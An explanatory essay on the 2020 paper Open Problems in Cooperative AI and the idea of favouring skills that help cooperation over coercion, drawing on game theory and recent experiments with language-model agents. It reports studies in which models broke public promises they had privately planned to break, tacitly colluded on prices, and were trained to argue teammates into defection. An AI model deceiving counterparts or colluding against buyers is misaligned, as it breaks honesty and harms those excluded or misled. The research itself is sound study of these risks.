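# Differential progress on cooperative capabilities: the argument in "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" and its later use

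## What did the 2020 paper propose, and where did the idea come from?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people, organisations and machines find and keep arrangements that leave them jointly better off. It covers both AI systems that cooperate and tools, such as translation software, that help people cooperate. Cooperative capabilities are the skills involved, such as reading another party's intentions and making promises that others can believe. Many of these skills are dual-use, since an agent that reads intentions well can use what it learns to strike a fair deal or to make an effective threat. Differential progress on cooperative capabilities is the idea that researchers should therefore prioritise the skills that help cooperation more than they help coercion.

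The field's founding paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), introduced the idea to the field. It set out a research programme and, near the end, its dangers. Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. His seven co-authors worked at the AI company DeepMind, and one of them, Kate Larson, also worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They finished a first draft in August 2019 and released the paper in December 2020 for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. According to a summary of the same title on GovAI's website, the paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation. The foundation later made differential progress a principle for its own funding.

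"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argued that AI research had mostly tried to make single agents cleverer and had neglected social intelligence, which it defined as the ability of groups to cooperate on the problems they face. The celebrated results of the time came from chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, all games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort papers on multi-agent situations by the kind of situation they studied, and then counted citations. Of the citations that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers gave to such work, around 10 to 15 per cent went to situations of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics and 4 per cent for other multi-agent research. They acknowledged that the keyword method is rough, but the gap is wide. They also saw the work as urgent,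 because cooperation depends on inherited vocabularies, norms and protocols, and AI systems deployed early could fix poor ones in place for a long time.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" defines cooperation as the effort of two or more agents to improve their joint welfare. It takes each agent's basic preferences as given and examines how agents with different preferences can do well together. Making a machine want what its owner wants is a separate problem, left to AI alignment research. How hard it is to cooperate depends on how far the parties' interests agree. Most interactions fall between full agreement and full conflict, and the paper calls these mixed-motive. For example, two drivers at a junction both want to avoid a crash, but each would like to go first. Coercion means getting something from another agent through threats or force. Cooperation benefits at least those who take part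 in it, which coercion does not guarantee.

### Four groups of capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues sorted cooperative capabilities into four groups and illustrated each with self-driving cars.

Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do, or to grasp the beliefs and preferences behind their actions. A car needs it to judge whether a pedestrian walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car. Communication is the sharing of information, as when a car warns the vehicles behind it of debris on the road. Commitment is the ability to make credible promises or threats. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic, and car B will make room only if A does not stay in B's lane. If A can commit to moving on, both get what they want. Institutions are the rules, norms and organisations that shape what everyone does. Congestion pricing is one example, and a navigation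 app that coordinates drivers' routes to benefit them all would be another, provided each driver had a reason to follow it.

Simple games show why one group of capabilities cannot replace another. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who both hunt a stag get a payoff of 1 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone loses 1.2. Both may understand these payoffs and still settle for hares, because hunting the stag is better only if a hunter thinks the other is at least 55 per cent likely to do the same. Communication can solve this problem. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to hunt the stag. Such a message is called cheap talk, meaning that sending it doesn't change the payoffs or commit anyone to anything.

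Promises that nothing enforces, known as cheap talk, don't solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, two players who cooperate get 1 each and two who defect get 0 each, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and the other player loses 0.5. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so neither has reason to believe the other's promise. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, which removes the dilemma. An institution can achieve the same result by making the players play repeatedly. If a single defection ends cooperation for good, the defector gains an extra 0.5 once and forgoes 1 in every later round. Defecting is then the worse choice for anyone who values a payoff in the next round at more than a third of the same payoff today.

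### Three concerns and two responses

The paper's section on downsides raises three concerns. First, agents that cooperate better may harm those they exclude, as firms do when they fix prices. Second, research on cooperative capabilities may also improve coercive ones, since many of the same skills serve both. Third, cooperation often depends on coercion and competition, as a contract depends on the penalty for breaking it, which makes it hard to separate the desirable skills from the undesirable ones.

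Dafoe and colleagues gave two answers, which are easy to confuse. The first is to be selective. They asked whether researchers can identify capabilities that are "disproportionately useful" for cooperation as opposed to coercion. Skill at cheap talk might qualify, because an agent that gains nothing from listening can ignore the channel. So might trusted mediators, reputation systems, norms against lying, and hardware that can verify what a machine has observed. For commitment, they suggested favoring multilateral devices, such as contracts, which take effect only when every party agrees, over unilateral ones, which an agent can use to bind itself without anyone else's consent.

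These suggestions are tentative: the one about cheap talk is qualified with "plausibly", and the one about contracts is phrased as a question. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also raises, but does not answer, the question of whether gains in cooperative and coercive skill can be separated in training, so that developers could prioritise the cooperative ones. It offers no test for telling favourable skills from unfavourable ones, and no rule for what to do with a skill that fails. Reading the passage as a worked-out policy would mistakenly attribute later developments to the 2020 paper.

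The other answer, which doesn't require sorting skills, is that large gains in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare on balance if many agents share in them, even if coercive skill grows too. "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" calls this the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. It supports the hypothesis with two theoretical arguments and one historical one, based on the expectation that gains in cooperation add up while gains in coercion largely cancel out.

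The two answers require different evidence. To be selective, a funder only needs to know which of two projects favours cooperation more, and could use that knowledge even if the field as a whole did harm. The hypothesis about broad gains is about the total effect, which depends on who acquires the skills. Being selective improves an already good outcome if the hypothesis holds, but if it fails, the case for research on cooperative capabilities depends much more on selection, which the paper left as an open question.

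### Differential technological development

The idea of steering progress by favouring some advances over others is older than Cooperative AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that bans offer weak protection. If a technology is feasible and promises large profits, someone will probably build it, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and, to some extent, in what order. Bostrom therefore advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

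Bostrom returned to the principle in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The forum post *Differential technological development* quotes a passage in which he argues that the effects of a technology depend on when it arrives, who develops it and in what context, and that funders can influence all of these by "turning funding spigots on or off".

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom wrote that developments that advance offence and defence equally are neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them and so extend their lead. By that test, a dual-use skill that helped cooperation and coercion equally would earn no priority on security grounds, though it might bring other benefits. Under the hypothesis about broad gains, the same skill would probably be good if enough agents had it. Bostrom also listed peace and international cooperation among the goals worth pursuing in almost any scenario,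 but as "developments outside technology". The 2020 paper in effect makes them part of technology by treating the ability to cooperate as something that engineers can build.

The fullest academic treatment is *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), which is linked to Cooperative AI through Dafoe, one of its five authors. It took climate change as its model. Governments that wanted to cut emissions could advance low-emission technologies, which supply the same energy at less risk, without waiting for a ban on fossil fuels. The paper proposed treating other dangers in the same way, by delaying technologies that raise a risk and bringing forward defensive, safety or substitute technologies that lower it. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), changed the title but kept "differential technological development" among its keywords.

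Solar power shows how the mechanism works. In *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that draws on the same work, co-author Anders Sandberg reports that the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total volume shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price to roughly a tenth of its starting level. Money spent while solar power was still uncompetitive therefore bought electricity and also helped bring about cheaper modules sooner.

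For this to work, someone must be able to foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues concluded that both are sometimes possible. Foresight is probably the harder of the two. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a shield against long-range missiles, which looks purely defensive but may make a country more willing to strike first because it is safe from retaliation. Opinions about which technologies to speed up also change over time. In 2002 Bostrom included superintelligence among them because it would help against other dangers, but Nielsen suspected that few people in 2024 would still classify it that way.

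The 2020 paper's debt to this tradition must partly be inferred, because the term "differential technological development" does not appear in its main text. The closest wording is in the discussion of competition. Dafoe and colleagues warn that if agents learn to cooperate by competing in rival groups, developers may struggle to "differentially train cooperative skill", because the same pressure also teaches the agents to coerce. Still, the paper's proposal strongly resembles differential technological development. Its authors thank Bostrom for comments, and Dafoe's part in the later article shows an interest in both ideas.

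### From separate technologies to skills in one system

That doubt marks the main difference between the two settings. Solar panels and coal plants have separate factories, investors and regulators, so a government can subsidise one and tax the other. But the skills of a single AI system may all come from the same training. If understanding other people's motives and exploiting them are largely the same skill, a developer cannot release the first and hold back the second until a defence is ready. Bostrom's principle, which relies on controlling the order in which capabilities arrive, is then of little use. Developers can still choose the training tasks and rewards, and the tests that a system must pass before release. Those tests can cover a system's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its abilities. Dafoe and colleagues asked whether researchers could build environments to test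 an agent's disposition to coerce.

The problem affects some of their candidates more than others. Reputation systems, trusted mediators, contracts and verifying hardware exist outside the agent that uses them, so a funder can pay for them separately and have them in place early, much as Bostrom wanted with vaccines. Skills of understanding and persuasion are part of the agent, and the older principle offers less guidance on them, because an ability to understand other minds has so many uses. Sandberg notes that the principle works best where a protective technology acts directly on the danger, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are mixed and hard to predict.

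A short 2026 note from the research organisation Forethought, *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, applies the principle at an intermediate scale, to whole AI models with different abilities. The note, which its author presents as work in progress, opposes plans to place all frontier AI development under one international project, because such a monopoly would delay the most helpful capabilities along with the most dangerous. It proposes limiting the monopoly to very large training runs aimed at automating AI research or chip design, or at producing potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Governments would meanwhile use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to speed up AI for forecasting, policy analysis and education, and for finding trades and treaties that benefit all sides. The author argues that a country should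 welcome its rivals having this last kind of AI too, since a rival that can spot a mutually beneficial treaty is a better partner for one. The scheme assumes that a model with permitted abilities will stay that way, but the author acknowledges that a third party could take such a model and give it prohibited abilities with some further training.

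## Can skills for cooperation be separated from skills for coercion?

Funding cooperative capabilities selectively makes sense only if some of them help cooperation more than they help coercion. Dafoe and colleagues saw overlap between cooperative and coercive uses in all four of their groups of capabilities.

Knowing what the other side wants, and what it can do without, helps extortionists as well as negotiators. Software agents could go further and simulate each other by running a copy of the other's program before they decide. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Kovařík and colleagues that simulation can produce cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but can also leave agents worse off by making new threats possible.

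Better understanding can undermine cooperation even when nobody makes a threat. Suppose two players know that their Prisoner's Dilemma will end after ten rounds. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the tenth round, because there is no later round in which defecting could lose them the other's goodwill. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Players who cannot follow the reasoning all the way back to the first round may both do better.

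Communication raises a similar problem when interests partly conflict. Honest speakers and liars both have to learn to sound honest. Lie detection protects people from deception, but a blackmailer can also use it to check whether a victim who claims to have no money is telling the truth. The ability to make binding commitments makes threats credible as well as promises. Someone who knows how rules shape behaviour can design a fairer voting system or one that keeps people obedient.

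### Punishment and rivalry

Removing everything coercive would also remove the penalties that sustain contracts and repeated cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues add that most people want parents to be able to restrain a child who runs towards a road, and want the state to hold a monopoly on violence. An agent that could never punish anyone would also be easy to exploit. A funder therefore cannot sort capabilities by whether they involve force or penalties.

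Competition between groups is a good way to train teamwork, because the opponents improve along with the learner and the task never becomes too easy. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that such competition plausibly drove the great advances in cooperation in biological and cultural evolution, from single cells to large states. But if agents trained this way learn both to trust their teammates and to bully outsiders, researchers cannot tell from the training score which of the two produced the wins.

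### Races to commit

Commitment has been studied the longest of the four groups. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that people may be able to constrain an opponent by binding themselves. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

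The seller could have used the same trick to hold out for $19,000, so the advantage goes to whoever commits first. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. Face to face, whoever says them first wins. If the two sides bargain by letter, however, both may sign before either letter arrives. They are then bound to incompatible offers, and there is no sale.

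*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) applied this reasoning to advanced AI. Agents that choose purely by expected consequences have an incentive to commit as early as possible, and commitments made too early can be disastrous. An AI system may also be able to bind itself far more firmly than a person can, for instance by handing a decision to a subagent with fixed instructions that others can inspect.

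The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in its 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If verification takes time, both may do so before either sees what the other has done. Promising to back down if the demands clash may not solve the problem, because each AI may reason that the other would exploit such a promise by demanding more, and so stick to an unconditional demand.

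The agenda therefore calls for "differential progress on cooperative commitments", which applies differential progress to a single group of capabilities. Its main candidate is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. Suppose two AIs are negotiating over the values of a successor, and one demands 50 per cent and the other 80. If talks fail, both will try to seize control, and one plans to set off a doomsday device. Each could add a clause that rules out the device and is valid only if the other adopts it too. Failed talks would then do less harm to both, even though neither has lowered its demand.

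The weakness of this arrangement is that agents may demand more if failure does less harm, much as insurance can make people careless. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to join only if joining does not encourage higher demands, and it treats the exact conditions as an open problem.

### Requiring everyone's consent

Dafoe and colleagues' simpler suggestion was to favour multilateral commitments over unilateral ones. Schelling's essay gives a reason to do so. A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can release the person who made it, but a threat works only if its target can't cancel it, because the target would do so at once.

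Two small games show what difference consent makes. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Without a contract, both defect and get 1. Suppose they are offered a contract to cooperate that binds only if both sign. A player whose partner signs gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If the partner refuses, signing makes no difference because the contract never takes effect. Both therefore have reason to sign, which raises each player's payoff from 1 to 3.

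The other game involves a threat. A has nothing and B has 10. A demands 6 and threatens to attack if B refuses. An attack would leave A with −1 and B with 2. If A cannot commit to attacking, B can safely refuse and keep the 10, because once B has refused, A would only lose by attacking. But if A can commit, B keeps 4 by giving in and only 2 by refusing. B therefore gives in, leaving A with 6 and B with 4.

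So far A has only moved wealth from B to itself, and the total is still 10. But real victims sometimes refuse, whether out of pride, by mistake or to discourage future threats. If B refuses and A attacks, the total falls to 1. If B refuses with probability p, the expected total is 10(1 − p) + p, or 10 − 9p. A's expected gain is 6(1 − p) − p, or 6 − 7p, which stays positive until B refuses about 86 per cent of the time. If B refused 80 per cent of the time, A would still gain 0.4 on average, while the expected total would fall from 10 to 2.8. A can therefore gain from making a threat even when it usually fails and destroys most of what the two sides had.

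If A's commitment had required B's signature, B would have refused, because signing would have left B with at most 4 instead of 10. Requiring consent blocks the threat but still allows the contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the kind of bias towards cooperation that Dafoe and colleagues were looking for.

The protection fails if A can make a binding threat before the contract is proposed. A then threatens to attack unless B signs a contract handing over 6. B signs, because signing leaves B with 4 and an attack would leave B with 2. B has formally consented, but only because the threat lowered the value of refusing from 10 to 2. Contracts can even make extortion easier. If B could pay only later, A would have to rely on B's word without an enforceable contract. Schelling noted that being unable to make an enforceable promise can protect people. Voters in a secret ballot cannot prove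 how they voted, which stops them from selling their votes but also protects them from coercion.

Unilateral commitments can also be used defensively. If B had first bound itself never to pay, A would have had nothing to gain from a threat. Schelling's example is a police officer who carries numbered tickets that nobody can erase and writes down the licence number before speaking to the driver. The driver can then no longer threaten the officer into dropping the matter. If nobody can commit unilaterally, B doesn't need this defence. But a partial restriction that stops B from committing and not A is dangerous. Favouring contracts is therefore a sound rule only where something also limits the threats people can make before they sign.

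### Messages that a listener can ignore

The case for cheap talk also rests on a kind of consent, because a listener who gains nothing from a channel can stop listening. This protects only listeners who can judge how honest the sender is. Suppose a listener gains 1 by acting on an honest message and loses 3 by acting on a dishonest one. Listening is worthwhile only if more than three messages in four are honest. A listener who knows the true rate cannot lose on average, since it will ignore the channel whenever the rate is too low. But a listener who believes 90 per cent of messages are honest when only half are will keep listening, and will lose an average of 1 per message.

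Listeners often have reason to doubt what current AI agents announce. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested language models in one-shot games where each agent announced its move before acting, and found that frontier models readily broke their public promises for their own gain. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran six games over ten rounds with three frontier models and recorded each agent's private plan, public announcement and final action. In the conditions with the most deception, agents had already planned privately to break more than 90 per cent of the announcements they broke. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, so a listener could not safely judge a model by its record in other games.

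Some models treated announcements as binding and others treated them as non-binding. When the two kinds played each other, a gap in payoffs opened at the start and lasted through all ten rounds. The agents with lower payoffs could discount what they heard, but being able to do so evidently did not close the gap.

An agent that judges honesty perfectly can still be worse off because others can send it messages. In the threat game, if A cannot reach B, A gains nothing by committing itself to attack, because B cannot respond to a demand it never hears. B therefore keeps its 10. If A can send a message, it can commit itself and truthfully tell B so. B then gets 4 if it believes the message and 2 if it ignores it. Schelling recognized the advantage of being unreachable, and gave the example of a kidnapper who cannot expect a ransom without a way to contact the family. But the target has to be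 unreachable before the threatener commits, because missing the message does not undo a threat that is already binding.

Cheap talk favours cooperation when the listener is a good judge and the speaker cannot make binding threats. If research on commitment makes such threats possible, better communication may help the threatener as well. A funder who rated communication and commitment separately would miss this interaction.

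### Mediators, reputation and verifying hardware

How much the remaining candidates favour cooperation depends on how people design and run them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reviews some known limits. A mediator may have interests of its own, as when an auctioneer exploits what bidders reveal. Reputation works only if monitoring is accurate and players are patient, and legal contracts are incomplete and costly to enforce.

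Reputation can also make a threat credible. Schelling observed that an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen, because everyone knows it must protect its reputation for later cases. A system that records whether sellers deliver what they promised favours cooperation more clearly than one that records who always follows through, on threats as well as promises.

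For hardware, the important difference is between verifying what a machine has observed and verifying what it will do. A tamper-proof recording from a self-driving car helps establish who caused an accident. A device that proves how a machine will act can support a treaty, but it can equally prove that a threat is real.

Another option, which Schelling described for trade talks, is to restrict what the parties may discuss. Two countries negotiating tariffs on cheese and cars can agree not to mention other tariffs until they have finished. They can then still bargain over cheese and cars, but neither can demand concessions by threatening a punitive tariff on something else. The rule also prevents any useful deals that would have linked the cheese and car tariffs to others.

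### Experiments with AI agents

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of these arrangements in *CoopEval*. They put six language models (counting one twice, with and without reasoning) into four games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. They told every model to maximise its own points and collected more than 50,000 decisions. They then changed the surrounding rules while keeping the games and models the same.

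Under repetition, the same players had an 80 per cent chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners and saw records of past play. Under mediation, they could let a third party, whose plan they knew in advance, move for them. Contracts let them agree on payments that depended on what each player did. For mediation and contracts, every player wrote a proposal, the players voted, and each then decided whether to use the winning proposal.

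In the table, a score of 0 is the payoff when everyone defects, and a score of 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.321 | not measured |
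| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.227 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, each of these arrangements can support full cooperation among selfish players, although universal defection is also stable. In practice they differed greatly, with contracts doing best and reputation worst. Extra information about earlier partners made reputation even less effective. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, the lead author, Tewolde, suggests that contracts make the new incentives explicit, whereas agents have to work out for themselves what a record of past play means. Tewolde also warns that the ranking applies only to the designs tested, and that a reputation system with agreed norms might do better.

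The results lend some support to the preference for multilateral commitment. Each of the six models scored higher on average with contracts than without them, as expected if agents sign only what benefits them. Tewolde and colleagues also cite earlier theory by Jackson and Wilkie, who showed that letting players promise payments unilaterally does not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later designs therefore let players accept or reject a contract before it takes effect.

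But the gains were unequal, so players who consent to a contract may do better without getting a fair share of the improvement. Under contracts, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.138, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o averaged 0.450. Since total payoffs in these games cannot exceed those of full cooperation, Gemini's extra payoff came at the other players' expense. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tested language models that negotiate their own agreements over several resources, and likewise found that the models did poorly when the parties' positions were unequal.

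*CoopEval* did not test harmful use. Its games had no outsiders whom a contract could hurt, and no player could threaten another with an attack. Tewolde and colleagues name collusion as a risk and advise caution, and Tewolde's post lists collusion, the exploitation of weaker agents and deceptive adversaries as subjects of continuing work. The scores measure how well each arrangement supports cooperation, but a claim of differential progress also requires measuring how well it supports coercion.

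*You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did test persuasion in both directions, using a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, each team's members argued in turn and then voted on whether to cooperate. The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 simulated games, kept the examples in which it argued well for cooperation, and trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on them. Teams of untrained agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a trained agent raised this to 62.2 per cent, and a fully trained team reached 95.6 per cent.

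To test whether the arguments mattered, the researchers let the trained agent announce its vote without giving reasons, and cooperation fell to 38 per cent. They also trained a control model on general reasoning problems instead, and a team of five such agents cooperated in only 31 per cent of rounds. The effect therefore came from learning to argue for cooperation, not from general reasoning practice.

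Hsing and colleagues then trained agents to argue for defection instead. When they placed one such agent among untrained copies of another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, cooperation dropped from 62 to 13 per cent. A single agent trained to argue for cooperation had raised the same model's rate to about 92 per cent. The researchers concluded that whatever disposition they trained into the agent would spread. Persuading teammates to defect is not coercion, since it involves no threat and they are free to ignore the argument, but the result counts against treating persuasion as a skill that favours cooperation.

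The researchers did achieve a separation in propensity, by choosing which arguments to train on. In a different simulation, where agents had to trade to survive, they instructed both trained and untrained agents to exploit others. The agents trained to argue for cooperation still completed 91.5 per cent of their trades, against 21.6 per cent for the untrained ones. This is encouraging for a developer who controls the training, but anyone else with the same method can train on the other set of arguments.

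## Would widespread gains in both kinds of skill do more good than harm?

If developers cannot separate cooperative skills from coercive ones, both will spread, and the value of research on cooperation will depend on their combined effect. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesized that "large and broadly distributed increases in cooperative competence" tend, on balance, to improve welfare broadly.

The hypothesis allows for some people to lose even if there is a net improvement, and the word "tend" allows for exceptions. It does not cover small improvements in skill, or skills that only a few firms or governments acquire. Dafoe and colleagues offered it as a baseline and left open when harm to outsiders, or growth in coercive skill, would outweigh the benefits.

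### Gains for members and losses for outsiders

The simplest argument for the hypothesis is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a "second-order" effect. Dafoe and colleagues thought it plausible that the direct gains would often exceed the harm in total if many agents gained the skill. But "second-order" describes how the harm comes about, not its size, and the harm can still exceed the direct gains.

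A cartel is an example. Suppose several firms sell a product that costs nothing to make, and buyers will take Q units at a price of 12 − Q. Competition drives the price down to 0, and buyers take 12 units. Their benefit, which is what the units are worth to them minus what they pay, is 72, and the firms earn nothing. If the firms agree to act as one seller, they earn the most, 36, by selling 6 units at 6 each, and the buyers' benefit falls to 18. The total drops from 72 to 54, because the buyers lose 54 and the firms gain only 36.

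Spreading the skill more widely may not help. Suppose there are two such industries, and the owners of each are the other's customers. Without cartels, each group of owners gets 72. If both groups form cartels, each gets 36 as a seller and 18 as a buyer, for a total of 54. If only one group forms a cartel, it gets 108 and the other gets 18. Each group therefore does better with a cartel whatever the other does, yet both end up poorer than they would be without cartels. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between groups, and it arises because everyone has learned to cooperate within their own group.

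The best reply is that the same skill can also work between groups. The two groups could agree to ban cartels, which would return both to 72, and competition law does roughly this. But a handful of sellers can organise more easily than millions of buyers, so a modest improvement in skill might let the sellers collude without letting the buyers stop them. This is one reason the word "large" matters in the hypothesis.

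Dafoe and colleagues gave their own examples. Criminals can trade using cryptocurrencies and dark-web markets, whose reputation systems help them decide whom to trust. Interest groups can work together to transfer wealth from the rest of society to themselves, which economists call rent seeking. A country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals.

### Price collusion by AI agents

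AI agents can reach cartel-like prices without making any agreement. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices for two competing firms. They told each model to maximise long-term profit, did not mention collusion, and let the models communicate only through their prices. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. The researchers then rewound some simulations and replaced a model's latest reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. Prices rose, which suggests that reasoning about avoiding price wars was part of the cause. Later tests with the much more capable GPT-5.2 also produced high prices.

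Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) studied markets with four sellers. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised joint profit was 2.05. A seller that cut its price to 1.50 while the others stayed at 2.05 would raise its own profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and reduce each rival's to 0.08. Despite this incentive to undercut, four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the extra profit available from pricing as a monopoly, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72 per cent. DeepSeek's model captured 24 per cent. GPT-5 Nano captured none, but buyers did not benefit, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

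There is also evidence from real markets. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Buyers there were worse off when more sellers had the technology. "Broadly distributed" therefore has to mean that the people a group might exploit gain the skill as well.

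Collusion of this kind can be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient AI sellers raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. This markup fell to 10 per cent when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one had less data about its rival. It rose to 36 per cent with three sellers but fell to 3 per cent with five.

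*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the way firms deploy the models also affects prices. Models that chose a new price every period after seeing their rivals' past prices could keep prices high. Models that worked from summaries of their own profits, and updated a mix of prices only periodically, moved towards competition when they played each other. Regulators may therefore be able to protect buyers by restricting the data that pricing agents see. The Cooperative AI Foundation's report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats collusion as a separate type of failure, alongside conflict and poor coordination.

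### Do gains in coercive skill cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues also argued that mutual gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who train equally hard gain no advantage over each other. Gains in cooperative skill add up, and may reinforce each other, because everyone benefits from having more cooperative partners.

A Tullock contest, a standard economic model of conflict, shows when this is true. Two sides put effort x and y into trying to win a prize worth V, and the first side wins with probability x^r/(x^r + y^r). The number r measures how decisive effort is. A side that puts in twice as much effort as its rival wins two times in three if r = 1, and four times in five if r = 2.

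When both sides spend x, extra effort raises a side's chance of winning at a rate of r/(4x) per unit, which is worth rV/(4x) when the prize is worth V. Each side keeps adding effort until this equals 1, the cost of a unit of effort, so each spends rV/4. The formula holds for r up to 2. If the prize is worth 100 and r = 1, each side spends 25, so together they spend half the value of the prize on fighting. Each side wins half the time and ends up with 25 on average. If r = 2, each spends 50, and on average neither gains anything.

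If training makes each unit of effort twice as effective for both sides, the factor of two cancels out of the formula, so neither the chances of winning nor the spending changes. Dafoe and colleagues are right about gains of this kind. But if the new skill makes effort more decisive, raising r from 1 to 2, the waste doubles from 50 to 100 even though both sides have improved equally. An AI system that reliably found an opponent's weakest point might have this effect, since a small lead would then decide the contest.

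In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the economist Jack Hirshleifer reached a related conclusion about societies without a government, where people divide their effort between producing things and fighting over them. He argued that such a society can last only if extra fighting brings sharply diminishing returns and incomes stay above what people need to survive. Otherwise it may dissolve into disorder or give way to a hierarchy.

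One defence of the hypothesis is that the two sides could use their cooperative skills to avoid the contest. If they split the prize without fighting, each gets 50, which is 25 more than from fighting when r = 1 and 50 more when r = 2. An agreement is therefore more valuable when conflict is more decisive. But a promise not to fight needs something to bind both sides, because a side that spends nothing can lose the whole prize to a rival that spends almost nothing.

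### Deterrence and the balance between attack and defence

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged that their argument works best for coercion that merely moves wealth between agents. For destructive capabilities, their argument relied on deterrence. They pointed out that nuclear weapons had not led to more destruction in the world, because leaders who had them became much more careful with each other.

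The absence of a nuclear war so far is less reassuring than it looks. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges near a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 47 per cent chance of getting through the 75 years to 2020 without one, so having done so is weak evidence that the risk was much lower. At the same annual risk, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a century would be 63 per cent.

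The aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis partly supports the view that cooperative skills can contain destructive ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their governments to reduce the danger of misunderstanding. But the line limited a danger that nuclear weapons had created, so it does not show that gains in destructive power cancel out by themselves.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe had examined the general problem of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their models of both ground invasions and cyberattacks, further investment favoured the attacker when investment was low and the defender when it was high.

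Software flaws show why. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance of finding any one of them. The attacker gets in if it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If each side finds a given flaw 10 per cent of the time, the attacker succeeds about 61 per cent of the time. If both improve to 50 per cent, the attacker's success rate rises to about 94 per cent, but if both reach 99 per cent, it falls to about 9 per cent. Equal gains help the attacker first and the defender later, rather than cancelling out, which is another reason why the size of the gains matters. Some weapons may not follow this pattern.

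### The success of larger groups

Dafoe and colleagues argued from history that larger cooperative structures seem to have been more effective than smaller parasitic or rival ones. They pointed to the evolution of complex cells, multicellular organisms, animal colonies and human society. Human culture shows a similar trend, from tribes to cities, states and a global economy. They inferred that better cooperative skills would probably favour larger and more inclusive groups.

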